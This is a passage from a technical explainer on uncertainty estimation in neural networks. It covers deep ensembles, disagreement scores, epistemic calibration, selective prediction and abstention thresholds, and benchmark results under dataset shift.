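An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In the Google-led benchmark *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated of the methods they tested on heavily corrupted photographs. To check whether size alone explained this, they doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in single networks. Under medium to strong corruption, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

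The two teams' results most likely differ because they chose their larger networks differently. Abe and colleagues picked one that matched the ensemble on familiar images, while Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters regardless of how the network then performed. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, but an ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network of the original size. If the extra filters brought little improvement on familiar images, Abe and colleagues' trend would predict little improvement on corrupted ones.

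This explanation works better for accuracy than for calibration, which Ovadia and colleagues measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Abe and colleagues found that a network's gap on familiar images is a poor predictor of its gap on shifted ones, so a network that matches an ensemble on familiar images may not match its calibration on shifted ones. On the newer photographs, ensembles had somewhat smaller gaps than the single networks' results would suggest. The types of shift also differ. Ovadia and colleagues used artificial corruptions, where Abe and colleagues' results were least regular. Even so, ensembles and single networks overlapped heavily on the most corrupted ImageNet pictures.

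An engineer can therefore sometimes replace an ensemble with one larger network, but not every larger network will match the ensemble's performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to do so is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance.

### Ensembles of ensembles

If larger networks resemble ensembles, an ensemble of large networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that this can make disagreement disappear. Suppose an engineer trains S groups of M networks and treats each group's averaged prediction as a single member. The disagreement score then splits in two:

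score over all networks = score between groups + average score within groups.

The rest of the derivation is short:

1. Each group's prediction is the average of M independent draws from the same source, namely training with a random seed.
2. By the law of large numbers, as M grows, every group's prediction approaches the average over all possible seeds.
3. Groups with identical predictions have a disagreement score of zero, so the score between groups falls to zero.
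4. The score over all networks does not fall to zero. It approaches a fixed value, and the average score within groups approaches the same value.

Suppose half of all seeds produce networks that give a photograph a 0.99 probability of showing a Soviet tank, and the other half produce networks that give it 0.01. Across many single networks, the disagreement score is 0.92 bits. If the networks are averaged in groups of ten, most group averages are fairly close to 0.5, and the disagreement score between groups is only 0.07 bits. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the formula now attributes 0.93 bits to randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), even though grouping the networks added no information about the photograph.

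Kirsch tested this by training 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and regrouping them, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement scores on images of house numbers moved towards zero and became slightly worse at separating those images from familiar ones. Part of the fall came from having fewer groups. If the score is proportional to the variance between groups, averaging twelve networks divides it by 12, and comparing only two groups nearly halves it again. In a small regression task, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and enlarged each from one network to 64. The disagreement still collapsed, as it did for random forests, which average many decision trees.

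Disagreement declines similarly as networks get wider, even without explicit grouping. Following an observation by Fellaji and Pennerath, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their layers. The table gives the average disagreement score on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. The last two columns show how often a random clothing picture scored higher than a random digit.

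| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Detection by disagreement | Detection by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| 8× | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| 128× | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

As the networks widened, disagreement on clothing halved, but disagreement on digits fell even faster, so detection improved slightly. Clothing's average score was about six times that of digits in the narrowest networks and more than eleven times in the widest. Ranking inputs by disagreement therefore still worked, but a fixed threshold would not. A threshold of 0.15 is below the average clothing score for the narrow networks and above it for the wide ones. Total uncertainty also detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did at every width. The improvement with width may be specific to digits, since Fellaji and Pennerath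 reported that detection became significantly worse with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch proposes that a wide network is a hidden ensemble, so two wide networks would agree for the same reason that two large ensembles do. Each layer adds up signals from many units, and this sum may average over different internal predictions much as an explicit ensemble does. Kirsch also notes a possible link to a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training reaches the same function from every starting point under suitable conditions.

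Kirsch looked for hidden ensemble members in one wide digit network by training ten masks, each of which kept a subset of the network's weights. The training rewarded masks for classifying digits well and for differing from one another. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks, but their total uncertainty was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. Because the masks were optimised to differ, the experiment shows that varied sub-networks can be extracted from a wide network, but not whether the network was already averaging over them.

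A second test used large pretrained image classifiers that average information from different regions of an image. Removing the averaging gave a separate prediction for each region. For one family of networks, disagreement between regions was better than the original network's entropy at identifying images it would classify correctly, but calibration got worse. Rescaling the original network's confidences removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and says they do not prove that hidden ensembles cause the collapse.

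### Errors that all members share

Disagreement also misses any error that every member makes. Suppose four networks have all learned to sort tanks by brightness, and they are shown a photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. They give probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 that it is American. The disagreement score is 0.003 bits and the total uncertainty is 0.13 bits. Both are low, so a system that used either one to decide when to ask for a label would answer "American" instead, and it would be wrong.

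Jiménez and colleagues place this failure in a standard decomposition from statistics. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error is

noise + bias² + variance,

where variance is how much predictions differ between training runs and datasets, and bias is the distance between their average and the truth. Noise is aleatoric. The other two terms are both epistemic, because a better model or better data could reduce them, but disagreement can reflect only the variance. Estimating the bias would require knowing the truth.

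A flexible network can be biased even when some setting of its weights would match the truth exactly. Weight decay and similar regularizers keep a network from fitting every detail of a finite dataset, and they push all members of an ensemble in the same direction. The KWIK guarantee relies on realizability, the assumption that such a setting exists, but this assumption is not enough to make an ensemble's disagreement trustworthy.

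Jiménez and colleagues show the problem with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. Its members all missed them in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the aleatoric (noise) estimate rose instead. This happens because a network that predicts a variance fits it to all the squared error left in training, including error from its own poor fit. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member is off by 0.5 in the same direction, each learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate is then 0.26, and its epistemic estimate is zero.

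In that example the total uncertainty still rises, so a system that abstains when total uncertainty is high would be cautious, though for the wrong reason. A shared bias is most dangerous when the training data don't reveal it, as with the tank networks. Those networks make no errors on their training photographs, so no leftover error raises the noise estimate, and both kinds of uncertainty look low.

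The ensemble also understated the variance term. Jiménez and colleagues measured that term directly by drawing 20 new datasets from the same curve and training ten networks on each. The spread across these 200 networks was larger than the deep ensemble's, which reflected only the choice of seed, as Jain and Bates's analysis also implies. Bootstrap ensembles understated the variance too.

Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers to combine several methods, treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, and check separately for bias using held-out data or expert knowledge. In the tank case, held-out photographs from the same two days would not have revealed the brightness rule, so engineers would have needed expert knowledge to find it. The advice about lower bounds suits deep ensembles better than Monte Carlo dropout, whose spread at a fixed dropout rate can be many times too large.

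### Conflict and ignorance

The formula for disagreement has a separate problem, which would remain even if the networks were perfect samples from the posterior. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that the disagreement score measures conflict between predictions more than it measures ignorance. Consider a learner that has seen no data and regards every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its disagreement score is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of its uncertainty count as aleatoric. A learner that is sure the answer is fixed, but doesn't know whether it is "yes" or "no", gets the maximum score of 1 bit, although it arguably knows more.

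These values make sense if the score measures how much a learner would learn from one label. One label removes the second learner's uncertainty but gives the first only weak evidence about an unknown probability, which would take many labels to estimate precisely. Houlsby and colleagues proposed the score for this purpose, and Kirsch defends it on similar grounds. A low score can therefore mean either that little is left to learn or that much is left but each label adds little. A system that answers whenever the score is low would confuse these two cases.

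The paper also objects to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A completely ignorant learner should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is random. The paper suggests that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the true randomness. The disagreement score has the opposite error for the learner with no data, because it attributes 0.72 bits to randomness without any evidence about how random the outcome is.

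Experiments with ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations showed similar problems. As the training set grew from 1% of the available images to all of them, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less ambiguous. Shrinking the images in test problems to a few pixels each made accuracy fall sharply, but the epistemic estimate usually stayed low. In another test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given random polygons. The ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, whereas with the Laplace approximation almost only the epistemic estimate did. Two methods can therefore both produce higher uncertainty for a strange input but give different indications of whether more data would help.

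### Epistemic calibration

Since nobody can observe a model's true ignorance, researchers usually judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by their usefulness in tasks such as detecting unfamiliar images. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposes a more direct test for yes-or-no questions. The test groups inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the ensemble members, then compares how often the answer is "yes" in each group with the members' average prediction. A model is epistemically calibrated if the two match in every group. Ordinary calibration is weaker because it pools all inputs with the same average prediction, so errors on inputs where the members disagree a lot can cancel errors on inputs where they disagree little.

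Let q be the observed frequency of "yes" in one set, m the members' average prediction and V their variance. The members' average squared distance from q is

V + (q − m)².

The members' average squared error, measured against the actual fraction q of "yes" cases, equals their variance V exactly when q equals their mean prediction m. Epistemic calibration therefore also means that the reported variance matches the members' actual squared error. Suppose four members predict 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 for each of 100 photographs, so that m is 0.5 and V is 0.24. If 50 of the photographs are "yes", the squared error is 0.24 and the model is calibrated on them. If 90 are "yes", the squared error is 0.40, which exceeds V by 0.16.

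Hoarau's expected epistemic calibration error groups inputs for which the members make similar predictions, then averages this gap over the groups. Hoarau proves that this measure approaches the true value as the data, the number of members and the number of groups grow, provided the underlying relationships are smooth. Exact grouping is difficult because the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the number of members.

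On a toy problem with two overlapping classes, most Bayesian and ensemble methods had small errors. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect because its assumptions fit the problem. Random forests were the worst of the methods designed to produce a spread of predictions. A random forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. The error rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise.

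For the image tests, Hoarau compressed the pictures with another network and turned each dataset into ten yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a cat or not?". Handwritten digits were so easy that some methods showed almost no error. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method that switches off individual weights did well. Random forests again did worst among the methods meant for this test, followed by Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in epistemic calibration.

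Hoarau also proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives. Among inputs with an averaged prediction of 0.5, half will be "yes" whether the members all gave 0.5 or half gave values near 0 and half near 1. Disagreement could still help identify which inputs would be informative to label, but it could not improve a forecast of which answers are wrong. If disagreement improves that forecast in practice, the averaged predictions must be miscalibrated for some patterns of disagreement.

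The test does not check whether the networks disagree enough. In the formula above, subtracting the reported variance from the squared error cancels V and leaves only (q − m)². Five identical copies of a well-calibrated network would pass with no disagreement. Dropout's good result is therefore compatible with Osband's objection that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate. The four brightness networks would also pass on photographs from the original two days, and would fail only when tested on labelled photographs of Soviet tanks under clouds.

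## Turning an uncertainty score into a decision to abstain

An uncertainty score does not by itself determine when a system should abstain. Someone has to choose a threshold, usually in four steps:

1. Run the trained model on held-out examples, which have labels but were not part of the training data.
2. Sort the examples from the least uncertain to the most uncertain.
3. Choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate below it acceptable, or one that sends a person no more cases than they can handle.
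4. In use, answer when the score is below the threshold and abstain otherwise.

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The table shows both for ten held-out photographs, seven of which the model gets right.

| Photograph | Uncertainty score | Model's answer | Coverage if it answers down to this row | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
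| A | 0.02 | right | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.05 | right | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.08 | right | 30% | 0% |
| D | 0.10 | right | 40% | 0% |
| E | 0.15 | right | 50% | 0% |
| F | 0.22 | wrong | 60% | 16.7% |
| G | 0.30 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| H | 0.45 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| I | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| J | 0.80 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.20, the model gives answers for five photographs and makes no errors. With a threshold of 0.50, it gives answers for eight and gets one wrong. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve can go down as well as up. Here the risk falls between 60% and 80% coverage because the model is right about photographs G and H.

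The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, about 0.096 in this example. Putting the three errors last would reduce it to 0.065, and a random order would give 0.30 on average. The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the order, so *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales it to be 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. The rescaled area in this example is 0.13.

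Ten examples are far too few to choose a real threshold. A model that is wrong 30% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five answers in a row right. Coverage is uncertain too. According to a formula in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), a threshold set for 80% coverage on 1,000 examples will typically miss that target by about 1.3 percentage points. Some methods add a safety margin and come with a proven bound on the error rate, provided that new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

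### Order matters more than calibration

A poorly calibrated model can be excellent at abstaining. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 95%. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 60% whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong.

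Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B's confidence is off by 40 percentage points on every prediction. Yet an investor who follows model B only when its confidence is 60% avoids all its errors. No confidence threshold can separate model A's errors from its correct answers, because both have the same confidence. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, also favours model A, at 0.05 against 0.23, because it includes levels of coverage at which model B's wrong answers are counted.

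Galil and colleagues therefore prefer two other measures. One is the largest coverage at which a model reaches a required accuracy. The other is the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. In the table, the error is more uncertain than the correct answer in 19 of the 21 possible pairs, or 90%.

Adjusting the scores without changing their order does not change the risk-coverage curve. If an engineer halves every score in the table, a threshold of 0.10 selects the same five photographs that 0.20 did. Calibration matters when the engineer sets the threshold by treating the score as a probability of error instead of by using held-out results. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, and it can only follow this rule if its stated probabilities are accurate.

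The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. This can change how inputs rank by confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the network's confidence is 57.6% for the first input and 51.2% for the second. At T = 3, it is 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input now ranks higher.

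Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are too rare to matter much. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well the networks abstained. Galil and colleagues found that it improved the ranking for most of the networks they tested. The fitted temperature, T, may explain part of the difference, since networks with T below 1 tended to improve and those with T above 1 tended to get worse. Histogram binning is a bad choice for abstention because it replaces similar confidences with one shared value, which erases the order within each group.

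Galil and colleagues compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, almost all of them using a single network's confidence as the uncertainty score. The best reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images. Another, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% at any coverage (the share of images answered), because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. A competitor with lower overall accuracy stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%, so it would have been the better choice for a system that needed 95% accuracy.

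Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, gave the most consistent improvement. Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the entropy of the prediction averaged over 30 runs per image, separated errors from correct answers less well than the same network's ordinary confidence. The study did not include deep ensembles.

### Choosing a score for the purpose

The best order in which to abstain on cases depends on what happens to them afterward. Suppose the labels of 100 photographs are as unpredictable as coin flips, so anyone would get about 50 wrong. On another 100, the model makes 35 errors and the best possible predictor makes five. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible on the answered photographs, the system should abstain on the coin-flip photographs first. If it refers cases to an expert as good as the best possible predictor, it should refer the other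 100 first, because that prevents 30 errors, while referring the coin-flip photographs wastes the expert's time.

Paplhám and colleagues call the avoidable part of the error the regret. For an exact Bayesian model, the disagreement score is the regret that the model expects, with errors measured by the logarithmic loss. Total uncertainty is the corresponding estimate of the whole loss, avoidable or not. Some systems have to limit both errors and regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score in that case is a weighted sum,

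(1 − λ) × unavoidable error + λ × regret,

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ it gives the same order as total error, and at λ = 1 only the regret counts.

Two other uses of uncertainty scores call for different quantities. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is among unfamiliar data with how common it is among familiar data, regardless of labels. The ideal score for choosing examples to label is the amount by which a label would reduce the model's errors on all inputs. This can differ from regret, which may be high on a very unusual photograph even if labelling it would not reduce the model's errors on other inputs.

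| Purpose | Ideal score | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid errors on answered inputs | Chance that the answer is wrong | Total uncertainty |
| Refer cases that an expert would get right more often | Regret | Disagreement score |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | How much commoner the input is in unfamiliar data | Disagreement score |
| Choose what to label | Expected drop in error over all inputs | Disagreement score or total uncertainty |

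Paplhám and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by ranking 14 methods separately on each task. They used images that several people had labelled and treated the distribution of the labels as the truth. On CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 labels each, a method's rank at identifying regret was almost unrelated to its rank at detecting unfamiliar images (correlations of 0.18 for similar images and 0.04 for very different ones). Rank at identifying regret had a correlation of 0.96 with rank at avoiding errors.

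The two tasks put these images in nearly the same order because regret made up 69% of the networks' loss on them. On a set of tree photographs, the researchers trained networks on the full distribution of labels, which reduced regret's share of the loss to 23%, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. Engineers who test a method only on clean benchmark images may therefore not notice that it confuses ambiguous images with ones the network has yet to learn.

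A measure of total uncertainty should also match the kind of error that matters, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. With five classes, one prediction might give 50% to each of two classes, with an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error. Another might give 60% to one class and 10% to each of the others, which raises the entropy to 1.77 bits but lowers the chance of error to 40%. A system judged by how many labels it gets wrong should abstain on the first input before the second, but ranking by entropy reverses that order.

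### The probly benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package of the same name and use it to compare 23 methods. They ranked inputs by total uncertainty to decide when to abstain, and used each method's epistemic score to detect unfamiliar images. The table gives some of their ImageNet results. The first column of numbers is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. The other two give the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

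| Method | Accuracy averaged over coverage | Detecting similar unfamiliar images | Detecting very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |

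A single network is a strong baseline for abstention. Dropout, the Laplace approximation and BatchEnsemble all did worse. The deep ensemble reduced the average error on answered images from 7.3% to 6.5%, but ensembles took about 25 hours to train, compared with three hours for one network. Some of the improvement probably comes from the ensemble's greater accuracy and would have appeared without abstention.

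The ensemble had a clearer advantage at detecting very different images, such as close-ups of textures, where it scored 0.820 against 0.779, but almost none on unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble at detection despite its poor result for abstention, so a method can detect unfamiliar images well without being good at predicting its own errors.

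These figures may understate what ensembles can do. Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from pretrained weights, and Fort and colleagues had found that different starting weights contribute most to an ensemble's diversity. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, the ensemble's average accuracy was 0.997, against 0.993 for a single network. Its score for detecting very different images was 0.928, against 0.912.

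A different uncertainty formula can also improve detection with the same ten networks, without further training. One alternative takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then calculates the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for a prediction within those ranges. On CIFAR-10, it raised the score for detecting very different images from 0.928 to 0.952.

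Hofman and colleagues also compared entropy with two other uncertainty measures. The choice made little difference for abstention, with the deep ensemble's average error on ImageNet between 6.5% and 6.8% for all three. Entropy did slightly better than the measure that corresponds to counting wrong labels, perhaps because the predicted probabilities were inaccurate.

The choice mattered a great deal for detection. A disagreement score based only on each member's chosen class is zero whenever all members choose the same one. With this score, the ensemble's detection of wildlife photographs fell from 81.5% to 75.3%, and BatchEnsemble's fell from 77.1% to 53.6%, barely better than chance. Total uncertainty detected unfamiliar images just as well in Kirsch's experiments with digits, but the benchmark does not show whether the same is true of its ensemble.

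### Deciding what to ask

The case for the disagreement score seems strongest when the system can ask for labels. Hofman and colleagues tested this by repeatedly letting models choose examples to label, retraining the models after each round, and averaging their accuracy over all rounds.

Total uncertainty generally did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. On an artificial dataset with five classes, the deep ensemble averaged 0.857 when it picked examples by total uncertainty and 0.783 when it picked them by epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout averaged 0.822 and 0.655. A single network that picked examples at random did better than all of these, averaging 0.875, and one that picked examples whose two most probable classes were closest averaged 0.890.

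On CIFAR-10, the ensemble averaged 0.843 with either score. A single network averaged 0.794 with randomly chosen examples and 0.815 with the closest-classes rule. Ensembles matched that 0.815 even with randomly chosen examples, so much of their lead came from predicting better rather than from choosing better examples.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help locate those boundaries. They add that the disagreement scores may be poor estimates. Paplhám and colleagues tested this possibility by giving the learner the true regret, which is known when many people have labelled each image. On a collection of datasets that includes plankton and microscope images, choosing images by true regret was typically no better than choosing at random, and standard scores such as entropy generally did better. On a dataset of faces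 labelled by apparent age, true regret beat random choice, but the standard scores generally did better still.

Better estimates of regret would therefore not solve the problem. The input where the model does worst may not be the one whose label would help most on other inputs. The evidence is still mixed, because Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier reported in 2025 that an epistemic score based on the chosen classes was consistently the best for choosing which labels to request. Benchmarks made of many ordinary images may also contain few images whose labels would be as useful as that of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

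### The gap to a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot ask how far a model's abstentions are from ideal, given its accuracy. A perfect selector would answer every input the model gets right before any that it gets wrong. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the selector's accuracy at coverage c would be 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The model in the ten-photograph example is 70% accurate, so a perfect selector could answer seven photographs without an error. The actual model gets six of its first seven right, a gap of 14 percentage points. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because the model and a perfect selector would each make one error in eight photographs.

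They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible rule gets some of them wrong.
- **Limits of the model:** The network is less accurate than the best possible rule on the inputs it answers.
- **Ranking errors:** The score puts some inputs that the network is likely to get wrong ahead of others that it is likely to get right.
- **Limited data:** A finite test set gives only an estimate of the gap.
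- **Imperfect training and dataset shift:** The optimiser may stop short of the best weights, and new data may differ from the old.

The sum of these parts is an upper bound on the gap, and it counts some errors more than once. Label noise and the limits of the model alone add up to the whole error rate on the answered inputs, and the gap can never exceed that rate. The formula printed for the limits of the model does not match its description, since it can be large even for a network that makes no errors. The list is more useful as a guide to possible remedies than as an exact account of where the errors come from.

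In experiments, the gap was smaller for larger networks and larger when labels were noisier. When a small language model answered multiple-choice questions, the area of the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that were hard but not noisy.

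On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot compared ordinary confidence, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks and a training method that revises the labels of uncertain examples. The ensemble reduced the gap most, by improving the order, and the revised labels helped slightly. Galil and colleagues point out that the area of the gap depends partly on accuracy, so this comparison alone does not prove that the ensemble's scores were better.

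A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether the classifier would be wrong. If it can do this better than the classifier's own confidence, the confidence is missing information that the features contain. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, the small network's advantage grew during training when the classifier was a single network, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed close to zero when the classifier was an ensemble. On the easier CIFAR-10 images it stayed close to zero for every method, so there was little for an ensemble to improve. This may also help explain why a single network does so well in some benchmarks.

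Rabanser and Papernot then changed the test data. They stretched, rotated and moved the points of a simple two-class problem, added blur, noise and other damage to CIFAR-10 images, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap widened as the changes became more severe. The classifiers were confidently wrong on many altered inputs, so answering only the most confident cases no longer removed most of the errors. A threshold that gave an acceptable error rate on images from the original hospitals could allow many more errors at the new one.

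## How the estimates hold up when the data change

Data from a new hospital, as in Rabanser and Papernot's cancer test, is one kind of dataset shift. Researchers also test models on artificially damaged inputs and on inputs from classes the model has never seen. A good uncertainty estimate would behave differently in each case.

| Shift | What changes | What a good estimate would do |
|---|---|---|
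| Corrupted inputs | Blur, noise or cloud hides part of the image, but the correct label stays the same | Confidence falls as fast as accuracy |
| New hospital or country | Equipment, patients and the share of patients who are ill may all change together | Likely errors still get the highest uncertainty, and the system refers more cases if the model makes more errors |
| Unseen classes | None of the labels the model can give is correct | Uncertainty is close to its maximum on every such input |

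An estimate can lose its calibration and still be useful for abstention. Suppose a tank classifier is used at a new site. It is 99% confident about half of the photographs there and gets 80% of them right. It is 95% confident about the rest and gets 50% right. A rule to answer whenever confidence exceeds 90% would answer for every photograph, with an error rate of 35%. But the more confident answers are still more often right, so an engineer who labelled some photographs from the new site could raise the threshold to 97% and cut the error rate to 20%. Referring the least confident half would have the same effect without labels.

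A loss of ranking is harder to repair. If the classifier got 65% right in both halves, the error rate would be 35% wherever the engineer put the threshold.

Abstaining when confidence is low also fails if the model is confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. If the classifier is 99% sure that a tractor is a Soviet tank, any confidence threshold that accepts the best tank photographs will also accept the tractor. Labelling more tanks would not reveal the problem, because tractors aren't among the labelled classes.

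### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large-scale comparison of these methods under dataset shift. They tested a single network's ordinary confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and mean-field variational inference. They also tested two methods that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only at the last layer. For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and made 80 damaged copies of each test set, using 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They fitted temperature scaling on undamaged images because those are usually all an engineer has before a system goes into use.

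The study measured accuracy and several properties of the predicted probabilities, including the Brier score and the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives that gap across the damaged copies. The upper quartile is the gap that a quarter of the copies met or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
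| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

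Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger, and ensembles held up best. Temperature scaling did well only while the corruption was mild. On CIFAR-10, its calibration gap at the lower quartile was 0.022, smaller than the ensemble's 0.031, but at the upper quartile it was well over 1.5 times the ensemble's.

Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain. Extra dropout runs and variational samples also helped little after the first five. For the last-layer methods, more samples made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, the median calibration of those methods was no better than that of a single network, perhaps because every sample of the last layer receives the same damaged features from the layers below.

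A small gap does not guarantee good predictions. On ImageNet, dropout had a much smaller gap than the single network but a slightly worse Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733 at the median. The ensemble did better than the single network on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667.

The ensemble's advantage in calibration did not extend to every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements from 37 million examples, then replaced some of the categories in the test data with random ones. The median calibration gap was 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.097 for the single network. The ensemble still had the better Brier score at most levels of shift, although dropout scored better when more than 60% of the categories were random. Temperature scaling worsened the Brier score.

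The order of the methods reversed on handwritten digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the researchers rotated or moved the digits a long way. It was also least often confident and wrong. This is consistent with the corner-pixel failure that Izmailov and colleagues found in near-exact Bayesian networks, since rotating or moving a digit does much less to trigger that failure than adding noise. Variational inference was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, its gap was 0.254 throughout, so large that the researchers left it out of their main plots.

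### Inputs from unseen classes

The digit networks did badly on Not-MNIST, a set of pictures of letters. Most methods gave confident, low-entropy predictions, even though no digit could be the right answer. A system that abstained below a confidence threshold would still have read many of the letters as digits.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods, which is desirable for classes the networks had never seen. Yet it was poorly calibrated on heavily corrupted photographs, so a method can handle unseen classes well and still fail on corrupted images of familiar ones.

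In a similar test on text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on ten newsgroup topics, then gave it messages on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods were least certain about the unrelated sentences, but only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics than about the old ones. The new topics are the harder test because the messages come from the same source as the training data and look much like it. Both last-layer methods did worse than a single network and were more confident in their wrong answers.

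The clearest figure for abstention comes from a test on DNA. Researchers trained classifiers on sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that also contained 60 unseen classes. Ensembles did best, but even when they answered only with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% of their answers were correct. When all the classes were familiar, the classifiers got about 80% of all answers right.

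The choice of formula also affects how well a set of networks detects foreign inputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained six types of model, including deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference, and computed several scores from the same predictions. On average, the disagreement score ranked a random house number above a random CIFAR-10 photograph 77% of the time. The generalized Hartley measure, which uses the range of probabilities that the networks give each class to measure how many classes remain possible, reached 83%. Computing it requires checking every subset of the classes, which becomes impractical when there are many classes.

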